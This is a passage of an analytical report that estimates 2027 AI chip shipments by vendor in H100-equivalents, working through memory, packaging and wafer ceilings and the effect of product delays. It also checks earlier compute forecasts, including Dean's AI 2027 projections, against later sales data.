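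**Google** discloses no TPU volumes, so the estimate again starts from Broadcom's revenue. For its fiscal quarter ending in spring 2026, Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue, 40% of it from networking. Epoch AI attributes 85% of the rest, or $5.5 billion, to TPUs. Dividing all of Broadcom's AI revenue by the price of a TPU would therefore double the count. Even after these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate of 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026 has a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

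By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping 2 million H100e of TPUs per quarter. Holding that rate for a year gives a low case of 8 million. An estimate based on Broadcom's revenue forecast is similar. In March 2026, the company said it expected over $100 billion in AI chip revenue in 2027. If 60% of that comes from custom accelerators, and Google's designs make up three-quarters of that share, TPUs would bring in $45 billion, enough for 3.75 million TPU v7s, or 8.7 million H100e.

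The high case doubles the third-quarter rate to 16 million H100e a year, or about 6.9 million TPU v7s. This is reasonable, since shipments had just doubled in one quarter. Morgan Stanley's late-2025 forecast of 5 million TPUs in 2027 falls between the two cases. An early move to eighth-generation TPUs could also raise compute without more chips.

**Amazon** occasionally discloses chip counts, such as the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but not revenue or price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly volume grew from 210,000 to 335,000 chips during 2025 and projects 390,000, give or take 30%, for the first quarter of 2026. If Amazon stayed at 390,000 a quarter but made only Trainium3 chips, it would add 2.0 million H100e in 2027. If volume instead kept growing at the 2025 rate of 17% a quarter, Amazon would add 3.8 million chips, or 4.8 million H100e. Anthropic has contracted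 for up to five gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, and OpenAI for about two gigawatts of Trainium. These contracts give Amazon customers for the higher volume but don't fix how much it will deliver in 2027.

**Huawei** is unusually open about its roadmap but discloses almost nothing about volume. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported plans to double production of its 910C chip in 2026. If total production stays at the 2025 level of 800,000 chips in the low case and doubles in both 2026 and 2027 in the high case, Huawei would make 0.4 to 1.6 million H100e in 2027, assuming every chip is an Ascend 950. Its 2025 chips averaged 0.66 H100e because they are faster in INT8, so switching to newer chips could lower Huawei's compute per chip in this unit.

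**Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI** also have their own chips. Meta is developing several generations of MTIA, and OpenAI agreed with Broadcom to deploy ten gigawatts of custom accelerators between late 2026 and the end of 2029. Subtracting Google's $45 billion from Broadcom's expected custom-chip revenue leaves $15 billion, which would buy about 2.9 million H100e at the TPU v7's compute per dollar. Microsoft's Maia could bring the total to 3.5 million. The low case is 1 million, which allows for the first products shipping slowly.

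### Where double counting gets in

A list of announcements can include the same chip several times. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* mentions "AI factory" projects with about 5 million GPUs. Nvidia will record revenue when it sells those GPUs, so a forecaster who adds the projects to Nvidia's shipments counts them twice. OpenAI's planned data centres overlap in the same way with its contracts for AMD and Broadcom chips, because those chips need data centres to house them.

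Nvidia expects the leading AI labs to provide only about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year, according to 东方财富网, because they rent much of their compute from cloud companies that buy the chips. A lab's rental contract and the cloud company's purchase can therefore refer to the same machines, as can some of the $2.5 trillion in orders that cloud companies have yet to fill, up from $2 trillion three months earlier.

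TPUs used to pose no risk of double counting because Google bought all of them. Epoch AI assigned them all to Google but planned to revisit this once Broadcom sold TPUs directly to Anthropic. The same TPU can now appear in Broadcom's revenue, Google's product total and Anthropic's capacity. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count every chip once, under its designer, and use contracts only to check whether the designer's volume is plausible.

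Production and sales can also fall in different years. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. A forecaster who estimates 2025 from factory output and 2026 from revenue will count any of those chips sold in 2026 twice. Factory output also includes some chips that never sell. After export controls tightened, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000–700,000 chips.

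Chips should be compared in the same number format, whether they come from one vendor or several. AMD advertises the MI455X at 40 PFLOP/s in FP4, which is 8.7 times the TPU v7's FP8 rating. When both chips are rated in FP8, the ratio is 4.3. The choice of format also changes the projections. In BF16, Nvidia's low case for 2027 would be about 22 million H100e instead of 43 million.

### The factories they share

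Nearly all these chips, except Huawei's, depend on TSMC for leading-edge wafers and for CoWoS, its process for joining dies and memory in one package. Their designers also compete for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same few makers. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's detailed methodology gives a slightly lower CoWoS share, 87%.

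The tightest constraint shifted from CoWoS packaging to HBM during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter and 84% in the fourth, as TSMC expanded capacity. Their use of HBM rose from about two-thirds of supply in 2024 to over 90% in late 2025, because Blackwell needs much more memory per chip than Hopper.

Memory is also the easiest limit to apply, since vendors publish the gigabytes in each package. The table shows each vendor's 2027 volume multiplied by the memory in its main product, using the TPU v7 for Google and Trainium3 for Amazon. It leaves out Huawei because the company relies on separate supplies.

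| | Packages, millions | GB per package | Total memory, billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6.2–8.2 | 288 | 1.8–2.4 |
| Google | 3.4–6.9 | 192 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Amazon | 1.6–3.8 | 144 | 0.2–0.5 |
| AMD | 0.3–0.7 | 432 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI | 0.4–1.4 | 216 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Total | 12–21 | | 2.9–4.8 |

The HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025, or 2.3 billion gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. Supply has to be projected in gigabytes rather than dollars because HBM4 is expected to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, three and a half times as much. Assuming output grows 40% a year, 2027 supply will be about 4.6 billion gigabytes. Failed packages might destroy 5% of it, leaving 4.35 billion. The low shipment cases need well under that amount, but the high cases need about a tenth more.

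Packaging gives almost the same answer. Epoch AI calculates the wafers needed as

**CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)**

A Rubin package has two dies of up to 858 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of 121 square millimetres each, for a total of nearly 2,700 square millimetres. Adding smaller dies and the gaps between components might bring this to 3,200. About 15 squares of that area fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, and a 95% yield leaves 14 good packages.

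Industry reports put TSMC's capacity at 65,000–75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. If TSMC adds another 30,000 during 2027, capacity will average about 115,000 a month that year. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a sale, so the average for chips sold that year is nearer 110,000 a month, or 1.3 million wafers a year. That is enough for about 19 million packages the size of Rubin, but the high cases require 21 million. The estimate is rough because Trainium packages are smaller than Rubin's and AMD's are larger.

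Leading-edge wafers constrain shipments less than HBM or CoWoS do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* argues that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, whereas AI already uses almost all HBM and CoWoS. But the newer accelerators are mostly moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where they will need a much larger share of the wafers. A wafer yields perhaps 40 good dies of Rubin's size, enough for 20 packages. If every package except Blackwell's needed that much silicon, the 2027 total would take 0.5 million wafers in the low cases and 0.95 million in the high ones. In late 2025 TSMC was shipping 3-nanometre wafers at a rate of 1.6 million a year, so AI would need 31% to 59% of that output.

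Those percentages are too high for TPUs and Trainiums with smaller dies, and TSMC is adding capacity. Still, Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined. The high cases would require TSMC to expand quickly or Apple and others to give up a lot of capacity, which helps explain why SemiAnalysis sees 3-nanometre wafers as a bottleneck.

None of these ceilings can prove that the chip counts are right. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that errors in the chip volumes carry through to the estimates of component use. The ceilings are more useful for ruling out impossible combinations.

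### One year's supply

The next table gives each vendor's cases in millions of H100e. The last column reduces every high case except Huawei's by 10%, so that the total fits within the memory supply.

| 2027 shipments | Low | High, separately | High, within the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 43 | 60 | 54 |
| Google | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| AMD | 3.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Amazon | 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
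| Huawei | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 58 | 93 | 84 |

Nvidia's share is 74% in the low column and 65% in the last column. The forecast depends more on the assumed price of Nvidia's Rubin than on anything the other vendors do. That price accounts for the entire gap between Nvidia's low and high cases, which is 17 million H100e, more than the other vendors' low cases combined.

Total compute under a memory shortage depends on which vendors get the memory, so an equal cut for every vendor is only the simplest assumption. A million gigabytes of memory is enough for about 31,000 H100e in Nvidia Rubins, 23,000 in AMD MI455Xs, 12,000 in Google TPU v7s and 9,000 in Amazon Trainium3s. The world total would be 87 million H100e if Google bore the whole shortfall and 78 million if Nvidia bore it by shipping fewer Rubins. Nvidia's $390 billion in purchase commitments suggest that it will get at least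 its share of the memory.

The low cases are also unlikely to happen together. They would use only two-thirds of the projected memory, even though Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales throughout the year. HBM output would have to grow only about 15% a year from 2025, instead of 40%, for the low cases to use all of it, and 48% a year for the separate high cases to fit. A vendor's bad year would probably leave memory for its competitors, so a central estimate should be closer to the ceiling than to the low total. About 75 million H100e, or 2.3 times 2026 sales, seems reasonable.

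Buyers also need facilities with enough power to run the chips. At 2.5 to 4 kilowatts for each Rubin and 2.9 for each Blackwell, Nvidia's chips alone require 16 to 23 gigawatts of new facility power in the low case and 21 to 31 in the high case. A forecaster who can't identify enough sites due to open by early 2028 to supply that power should lower the estimate of running compute, even if Nvidia is likely to sell the chips.

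## Discounting for late products and slow ramps

The range of 58 to 84 million H100e for 2027 assumes that products arrive on time. Some will be late, but this reduces total compute only modestly because factories can keep making the older chip until the new one is ready. In the example below, Rubin Ultra arrives two quarters late and contributes nothing in 2027, but world shipments fall by only 4–7%.

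### Four ways to fall short

On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis published six posts about Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra. 龙's Chinese news report, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, relays the posts' claims, which include an example of each way a product can fall short of its roadmap.

| Shortfall | What changes in the forecast | SemiAnalysis's example |
|---|---|---|
| Late launch | The start date | Kyber rack, more than 12 months late |
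| Slow ramp | The new product's share of output each quarter | Eight-rack NVL576, late or limited to small volumes |
| Reduced specification | Throughput per package | Rubin Ultra with two dies instead of four |
| Cancelled configuration | Its volume becomes zero, and its parts may go elsewhere | NVL72x2, two Oberon racks placed back to back |

The first three change different terms in one formula:

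**H100e shipped = packages × [new share × new H100e + (1 − new share) × old H100e]**

Here "new share" is the new chip's fraction of packages shipped that quarter, and the H100e values are per package. A late launch delays the rise in new share, and a slow ramp makes that rise more gradual. A reduced specification lowers the new chip's H100e.

Only some cancellations remove compute. NVL72x2 was a stopgap for Kyber, and cloud companies rejected it as odd and hard to maintain. Dropping it removed no chips, since the same GPUs can go into ordinary racks. Cancelling Rubin CPX did remove compute. SemiAnalysis described a rack with 144 CPX processors alongside its 72 Rubins, which would have had 2.2 times the dense FP4 throughput of the Rubins alone. The cancellation freed no HBM for making more Rubins, because CPX used a cheaper kind of memory.

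Specifications can also improve before launch. SemiAnalysis listed Rubin at 33.3 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 in that article, and Nvidia now lists 35. A forecaster should therefore allow for some increase in throughput, though for Rubin Ultra the reported halving matters much more.

Nvidia may have halved Rubin Ultra partly to keep its 2027 date, so a forecaster who applies both a typical delay and a typical specification cut to the same product will probably discount it too much.

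### The dispute over Kyber

The midplane, the circuit board that SemiAnalysis blamed for the delay, connects Kyber's vertical trays of GPUs to the network switches behind them. According to 龙, the board has 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, and its wires are no more than 25 micrometres wide. Replacing the midplane with cables would take more than 20,000 of them.

Nvidia denied the report, stating that its roadmap had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). This is firmer than "intact", the word Tom's Hardware quoted. Nine days after the posts, Huang told reporters in Tokyo that claims of manufacturing delays were "not true" (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). But Huang did not address the rumoured Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

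Nvidia's assurance in November that its roadmap was "on track" doesn't settle the matter, because Nvidia could still deliver Rubin Ultra in 2027 by shipping the chips in Oberon racks. 东方财富网 reports that Nvidia's co-packaged optics, which put optical links next to the switch chip, have entered mass production. This may not help NVL576, which needs such optics to join its eight racks. SemiAnalysis expects the optical version of the NVLink switch only with Feynman, and the optics in production could be for Nvidia's ordinary network switches, which also use them.

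Nvidia answered SemiAnalysis's specific claim about a particular part in general terms. A reasonable estimate is a 75% chance that Kyber won't reach volume production until 2028.

A forecast of peak compute hardly depends on who is right, because the GPUs for 1,000 Kyber racks would fill 2,000 Oberon racks and have the same total FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis itself expects Nvidia to make up the gap by selling many more Oberon racks, for both Rubin and Rubin Ultra. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites Taiwanese supply-chain sources who think a delay is unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap or global server supply.

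Buyers would lose the ability to link 144 GPUs over NVLink, since an Oberon links only 72. If each two-die package has 512 GB of memory, the linked GPUs would share 37 TB instead of 74 TB. Since 37 TB is still about 25 times what Kimi K3's parameters need at 4 bits, most models would run well. The loss would mainly affect operators serving much larger models, or serving many users at high speed. For those operators, half seems a reasonable upper limit for the discount on delivered throughput, because better links and larger groups of users explained at most a factor of two in Rubin's own tests. For training, the discount is probably close to zero.

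Some buyers might switch to competitors. SemiAnalysis argues that the delay gives AMD's MI500 series and Google's next TPUs a chance to link more chips than Rubin Ultra can. Switching would change the vendors' shares more than total compute worldwide, because the vendors all draw on the same supply of memory and packaging.

### How late earlier products were

The table measures delays from the start of the period Nvidia promised to the start of volume shipments. Nvidia gave the first two dates when it launched the chips and the other two in its March 2025 roadmap.

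| Product | Promised | Volume shipments began | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Third quarter of 2022 | Early 2023 | about 6 |
| Blackwell | Later in 2024 | November 2024 | about 4 |
| Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | July–September 2025 | 0–2 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | August–October 2026 | 1–3 |

For Blackwell, the count starts in July 2024. The typical delay is about three months, and only the H100 missed its window entirely. Four products are a small sample, and the dates for the first two are approximate.

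New racks have a worse record of delays than new chips. Nvidia introduced the Oberon rack with Blackwell, and The Next Platform described the GB200 rack as still ramping in March 2025, about eight months after July 2024. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, the two products with the shortest delays, reused Oberon. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) calls the Rubin rack the second generation of that design. Rubin Ultra in an Oberon rack should therefore have a delay closer to Rubin's, while Feynman, which needs the Kyber rack, could easily have one closer to Blackwell's.

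A product can still ship on time after reports of production problems. Wccftech reported that a change to Rubin's heat spreader, the metal lid that carries heat away from the dies, had delayed the product's production, but Nvidia still shipped Rubin in volume within the promised half-year.

### From a launch date to quarterly output

A new chip takes several quarters to replace its predecessor, and its output follows an S-shaped curve. At first, defects, testing and rack assembly limit output. It then climbs quickly as suppliers solve these problems, and levels off once the new chip has taken over most of the production lines.

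Rubin brought in about $20 billion in its first volume quarter, compared with $11 billion for Blackwell, and Nvidia called it the fastest ramp in its history. According to Blackwood, Rubin racks were running at five cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But Nvidia as a whole had grown, so Rubin made up only 19% of data-centre revenue in its first volume quarter, compared with 31% for Blackwell. By that measure, Rubin started replacing older chips more slowly than Blackwell did.

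A simple curve that starts near Rubin's 19% is

**New share in quarter q = 1 ÷ (1 + 4^(2 − q))**

where *q* is 1 in the first quarter of volume shipments. The new chip makes up 20% of packages in that quarter, then 50%, 80% and 94%. This may be too slow for an upgrade that fits an existing rack. In the quarter to October 2025, Blackwell Ultra already brought in about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). It would then be better to start the curve at 30% or more.

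The launch date needs a skewed distribution, because a chip can't arrive much before the promised period but can arrive a year after it starts. One option is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The four products above suggest a median delay of one quarter. Setting the 90th percentile at three quarters gives about a 20% chance of a delay longer than two quarters and a 5% chance of one longer than a year. For a new rack, a median of three quarters seems safer, though the only evidence for it is the GB200 rack and the reports about Kyber.

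For each simulated future, the forecaster draws a delay, shifts the ramp curve by that amount, and multiplies the new chip's share in each quarter by the total number of packages. The remaining packages are assigned to the previous chip.

### Rubin Ultra two quarters late

Suppose Nvidia can ship 1.6 million Rubin or Rubin Ultra packages in the third quarter of 2027 and 2.0 million in the fourth, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of 4.3 to 6.2 million Rubins for the whole year. Suppose also that a two-die Rubin Ultra is 25% faster than Rubin, so it counts as 11 H100e, compared with 8.8 for Rubin. The table shows the second half of 2027 if Rubins make up all the shipments that aren't Rubin Ultra.

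| | On time | One quarter late | Two quarters late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultras, millions | 1.32 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rubins, millions | 2.28 | 3.20 | 3.60 |
| Rubin Ultra compute, million H100e | 14.5 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Rubin compute, million H100e | 20.1 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| Total, million H100e | 34.6 | 32.6 | 31.7 |

A two-quarter delay cuts Rubin Ultra's output by 14.5 million H100e but the total by only 2.9 million, or 8%. A one-quarter delay removes 70% of the Rubin Ultras shipped in 2027 but only 6% of Nvidia's compute for the half-year.

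Nvidia might not be able to fill every place. If it replaces only some of the missing packages, the loss is

**H100e lost = missing packages × (new H100e − fill rate × old H100e)**

The next table applies this formula and the ramp curve to several shortfalls. The last column compares each loss with the central estimate of 75 million H100e for all vendors in 2027.

| What goes wrong | H100e lost in 2027, millions | Share of world shipments |
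|---|---|---|
| Kyber is late, but all Rubin Ultras ship in Oberon | 0 | 0% |
| Rubin Ultra ramps half as fast | 1.5 | 2% |
| Rubin Ultra is on time but no faster than Rubin | 2.9 | 4% |
| Two quarters late, Rubins fill every place | 2.9 | 4% |
| Two quarters late, Rubins fill 80% | 5.2 | 7% |
| Two quarters late, nothing fills the gap | 14.5 | 19% |

Simply deleting a late product from a forecast gives the last row, which is five times the loss with full replacement.

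Nvidia has filled such a gap before. While it was correcting a manufacturing flaw in Blackwell in 2024, it sold more than $10 billion of H200s in the quarter to October, and its data-centre revenue still rose 17%. Older chips also sold well alongside Rubin. In the quarter to October 2026, data-centre revenue excluding Rubin's $20 billion was about $88 billion, compared with $89 billion the quarter before. This shows that the older production lines were still busy, though not that Nvidia could have made extra Blackwells if Rubin had been late.

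Rubin should be an easier substitute for Rubin Ultra than Blackwell would have been for Rubin. Blackwell uses an older manufacturing process than Rubin, whereas Rubin and Rubin Ultra can probably share wafers. Rubin Ultra uses HBM4E memory instead of Rubin's HBM4, so suppliers would need some notice to switch. A fill rate of 80–100% seems reasonable if Nvidia learns of a Rubin Ultra delay a few months ahead.

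If memory limits production, a delay to Rubin Ultra could even increase peak compute. A 512 GB Rubin Ultra would need 1.8 times as much memory as a Rubin for only 1.25 times the compute. The memory set aside for 1.32 million Rubin Ultras would be enough for 2.35 million Rubins, or about 21 million H100e instead of 14.5 million. The 21 million figure is an upper limit, because Nvidia would also need enough dies and packaging capacity for the extra million packages.

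The estimate of 43 to 60 million H100e for Nvidia in 2027 counted every new package as an ordinary Rubin, so it already excludes any gain from Rubin Ultra. A forecaster who starts from that range should lower it only if there aren't enough Rubins to make up all the packages counted. If Rubin Ultra arrives on time, it would add about 3 million H100e.

A two-quarter delay removes more compute in 2028 than in 2027. An on-time Rubin Ultra would have reached 80% of packages by early 2028, but a late one would be starting at 20%. If Nvidia ships 2.0 million packages a quarter that year and Feynman has not yet displaced them, the delay removes another 5.6 million H100e. That is two-thirds of the total loss, and a forecast that reports only year-end 2027 would omit it.

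A delay to Feynman could lose a larger share of the planned compute. If a Feynman package has twice the compute of the one it replaces, substituting the older package for every delayed one recovers only half of the missing compute, compared with 80% in the Rubin Ultra example. Feynman will probably also use a newer manufacturing process, so Nvidia would need to have kept enough wafers on order for the older process. With a fill rate of 80%, a delay would remove 60% of the compute that Feynman was due to supply in that period.

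## How earlier compute forecasts have fared

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would have 40 million H100e of AI compute at the end of 2026. Vendors will probably have sold about 52 million by then, which would make the forecast 23% too low. That is a small error for a total growing more than fivefold in under two years. Some of the forecast's inputs had larger errors, but these partly cancelled out.

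### The AI 2027 forecast

In Dean's forecast, throughput per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold a year (Epoch AI's historical trend) and the total area of chips produced grows 1.65-fold. The combined rate is about 2.25-fold a year, enough to raise the stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

The 1.65 came from packaging and HBM, which Dean expected to limit production. Suppliers planned to expand both by about 1.6-fold a year. Dean thought they would beat those plans and double capacity each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because taller memory stacks and more complex packages are harder to make.

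| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-sized chips made, millions | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| H100e per H100-sized chip | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e made, millions | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock, million H100e | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost of ownership per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Data-centre spending, billions | $110 | $270 | $400 | $600 | $1,000 |
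| Power per H100e, watts | 1,300 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Total power, gigawatts | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The 2023 and 2024 columns were estimates of the past, so only the last three test the forecast.

### The total so far

The next table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's sales data, in millions of H100e. The last two columns use Voronoi's fourth-quarter sales and Epoch AI's 2.5-fold growth rate, as in the earlier estimate of installed compute.

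| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Dean | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Sales, Epoch AI's data | 1.3 | 5.3 | 14 | 33 |
| Stock, Dean | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 |
| Total sold, Epoch AI's data | 1.6 | 7 | 20 | 52 |

Dean's 2023 starting point was more than twice Epoch AI's later count, even with 0.3 million H100e added to that count for chips that Nvidia sold before 2022. Dean's estimate of Nvidia's 2023 sales was close to Epoch AI's, at 1.2 million against 1.1 million. But Dean included another 0.8 million for other vendors, mostly Google, while Epoch AI's data show only 0.2 million for Google.

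Dean also drew on Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI scaling can continue through 2030. Its ranges for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone add up to 1.1–4.0 million H100e at the start of 2024. Only the low end fits Epoch AI's newer data, and Dean's estimates fell in the middle. The study's estimates of the existing stock therefore now look high, but it is too early to judge its chip-supply projection, which is for 2030.

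From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, the stock grew 4.5-fold in Dean's table and more than tenfold in Epoch AI's data. Dean's forecast of 10 million for March 2025 was close to the 9.5 million in the sales data, partly because the forecast started too high and grew too slowly, so it crossed the actual total in 2025. Since March 2025, the actual total has grown about 2.6-fold a year, passing Dean's forecast of 40 million around September 2026, a quarter earlier than predicted.

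The accuracy of Dean's 2025 forecast of 18 million also depends on which count it is compared with. The forecast was up to 20% too high against Epoch AI's first published total of more than 15 million, 5% too high against the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and about 10% too low against the later total of 20 million. Stanford HAI reports the same 3.3-fold growth rate as Epoch AI, so its total is probably a version of the same data and not an independent check.

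If we count only chips in operation, Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was 50% too high, based on the lower of Epoch AI's estimates (12 million H100e). Dean's 2026 forecast nearly matches the roughly 37 million H100e likely to be running. Total sales are the fairer comparison, though, because Dean calculated the stock by adding up production and deducting only a little for lost chips.

### Which errors cancelled

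Converting sales into H100-sized dies lets us check Dean's two growth rates separately. If each Blackwell GPU counts as two such dies, the chips Nvidia sold in the first three quarters of 2025 averaged 1.1 H100e per die, or 1.2 without the deliberately weakened H20, compared with Dean's figure of 1.22. Dividing 2025 sales in H100e by 1.2 gives about 12 million dies, a third more than the 9 million in the forecast, so nearly all of that year's error was in volume.

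Dean's 2026 forecast was too low for chip volume and too high for performance per chip. If Rubin supplies about 5 million of the year's 33 million H100e, vendors will have sold roughly 24 million H100-sized dies, averaging 1.4 H100e each. Dean expected 16 million dies averaging 1.64 H100e, so the volume forecast was too low by a third. The chips were less advanced than Dean expected because Blackwell still made up most sales. These figures are rough because they assume that other vendors' chips resemble Nvidia's.

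On this estimate, chip volume doubled in both years, which is the growth Dean expected before dividing by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing. That allowance seems to have been the mistake. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks in 2025, as Dean had predicted.

Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, after which they would slow the growth in chip volume to about 1.25-fold a year. But SemiAnalysis was already describing a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. If the slowdown starts early, growth in compute would fall to about 1.7-fold a year (1.35 × 1.25) before 2028.

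Dean forecast that Rubin would reach 6 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which was too high, as Nvidia lists 4. But the forecast was too low in Dean's own unit, which multiplies operations by their bit length. It came to about 6 H100e, and the finished chip comes to 8.8. Dean had assumed that Rubin would speed up equally in every number format, but Nvidia concentrated on the shorter ones.

The 16-bit forecast combined a 1.2-fold increase in die size, a 1.7-fold gain from the newer manufacturing process and a 1.1-fold gain from everything else. Blackwell's two dies were already close to the maximum size, so the 1.2-fold increase was not realistic. A forecaster could have recognized this in 2025 without knowing anything about Rubin's design.

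The choice of number format will matter much more for the 2027 forecast. Adding 2027 sales, estimated earlier at 58 to 84 million H100e, to the 52 million gives a total of 110 to 136 million, above Dean's 100 million. Counting Nvidia's Rubins in BF16 instead would lower the total to roughly 85 to 105 million, which could make Dean's forecast look right because of a unit it didn't use.

Dean's forecasts for individual companies had larger errors than the forecast for the world total. Dean's figures imply that xAI would have about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates 0.6 to 0.7 million. For Meta, the forecast was 2.7 million against an estimated 2.3 million, and for Google, 4 million against 5 million. The forecast for OpenAI was closer. Dean expected it to use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates of 0.4 million at the start of the year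 and 1.7 million at the end imply an average of about 0.9 million if growth was at a constant percentage rate.

### Money and power

Buyers spent more than Dean expected. Dean forecast that data-centre spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027, but in May 2026 Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach that annual rate before the end of the year. Spending $1 trillion on 33 million H100e would be $30,000 each, compared with $24,000 from Dean's totals for 2026. The true cost is below $30,000, because spending rose during the year and so totalled less than the year-end rate, but some of the extra money probably went on higher costs per H100e. A forecaster who had known the 2026 budget and used Dean's cost per H100e would therefore have overestimated compute.

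Rubin may bring costs back towards the forecast. A Rubin GPU with its share of the rack and building costs $138,000, or about $15,700 per H100e, which is close to Dean's forecast of $15,000 for 2027. The reported 15% price rise would bring that to about $17,500.

The power forecast was worse. Dean expected the world's AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts for 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 0.83 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's first count implies 1.3 to 1.7 kilowatts each, depending on the overheads assumed, so Dean's figure was too low by a factor of 1.6 to 2. This is mainly because Dean allowed 1,000 watts of data-centre power per H100, when the server alone can draw 1,275 watts per H100.

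Dean's forecast of relative efficiency was much more accurate. Dean predicted that Rubin would do 1.81 times as much 16-bit work per watt as the H100, and the rated figures give 1.6 times. The forecast of total power was still off because it started from an incorrect H100 figure.

### The AI Futures Project's grades

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The scores measure pace, so 50% means that events were moving half as fast as in the scenario. The overall score was about 65%. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, but the published discussion gives no separate score for them.

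The compute predictions probably did better than the others. Counting every prediction equally, with compute making up almost half of the total, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category, which limits the weight of compute, gave 58–66%. The project prefers averaging by category because most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns what AI can do with a given amount of compute, not how much compute there will be.

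The grade also predates some of the 2025 sales data. Measured by the total sold, compute has since grown at about 1.2 times the scenario's forecast pace from March 2025 to the end of 2026.

### Extending Nvidia's trend

A simpler forecast, which extends the trend in Epoch AI's older series on Nvidia's installed compute, did worse. That series grew 2.3-fold a year and ended in late 2024 at 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 3.9 million H100e if it counts dense 16-bit operations. At that growth rate, the total would be 9.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 21 million a year later. The sales data, with older chips added, give 13.9 million at the end of 2025, 1.5 times the projection. If Nvidia keeps two-thirds of the world total, it will have about 35 million at the end of 2026, or 1.7 times the projection.

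The forecast's starting point and growth rate were both too low, and the errors compounded. The sales data put Nvidia's stock at the end of 2024 at about 5.0 million H100e, 1.27 times the starting point, partly because they include the first Blackwells and the older series doesn't. The stock then grew 2.8-fold in 2025 instead of the forecast 2.3-fold, which added a further factor of 1.21.

The older series also allows a test on earlier years. The projections in the table start from three dates and assume that growth continues at the average rate of the two years before each date. Each entry is the projection divided by the value Epoch AI later recorded, so a number above 1 means the projection was too high.

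| Projected from the end of | Growth assumed | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.5-fold | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.50 | 1.36 | – |
| 2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.75 | – | – |

The projections from 2021 and 2022 were too high for 2023, when growth was slow, and the projection from 2023 was too low for the recovery that followed. Extrapolating recent growth led to errors in both directions, so the low forecasts of 2025 don't justify raising every new forecast.

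Some of this may be measurement error. In the older series, the stock of Nvidia compute grew 1.7-fold during 2023, whereas the sales data imply growth of about 2.9-fold. Because these estimates differ so much, even a perfect forecast could score poorly against one of them.

### How much error to allow per year

The error factor is the larger of the forecast and the outcome divided by the smaller, which allows overestimates and underestimates to be compared. Dean's stock forecast has an error factor of 1.1 after nine months and 1.3 after 21 months. Extending Nvidia's 2.3-fold trend gives an error factor of 1.5 after one year and 1.7 after two. Error factors for the six tests in the table range from 1.04 to 1.5.

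A forecast needs one allowance for error in the starting stock and another for error in the growth rate, which compounds. A simple rule that fits these cases is

**Error factor after *n* years = 1.2 × 1.2^n**

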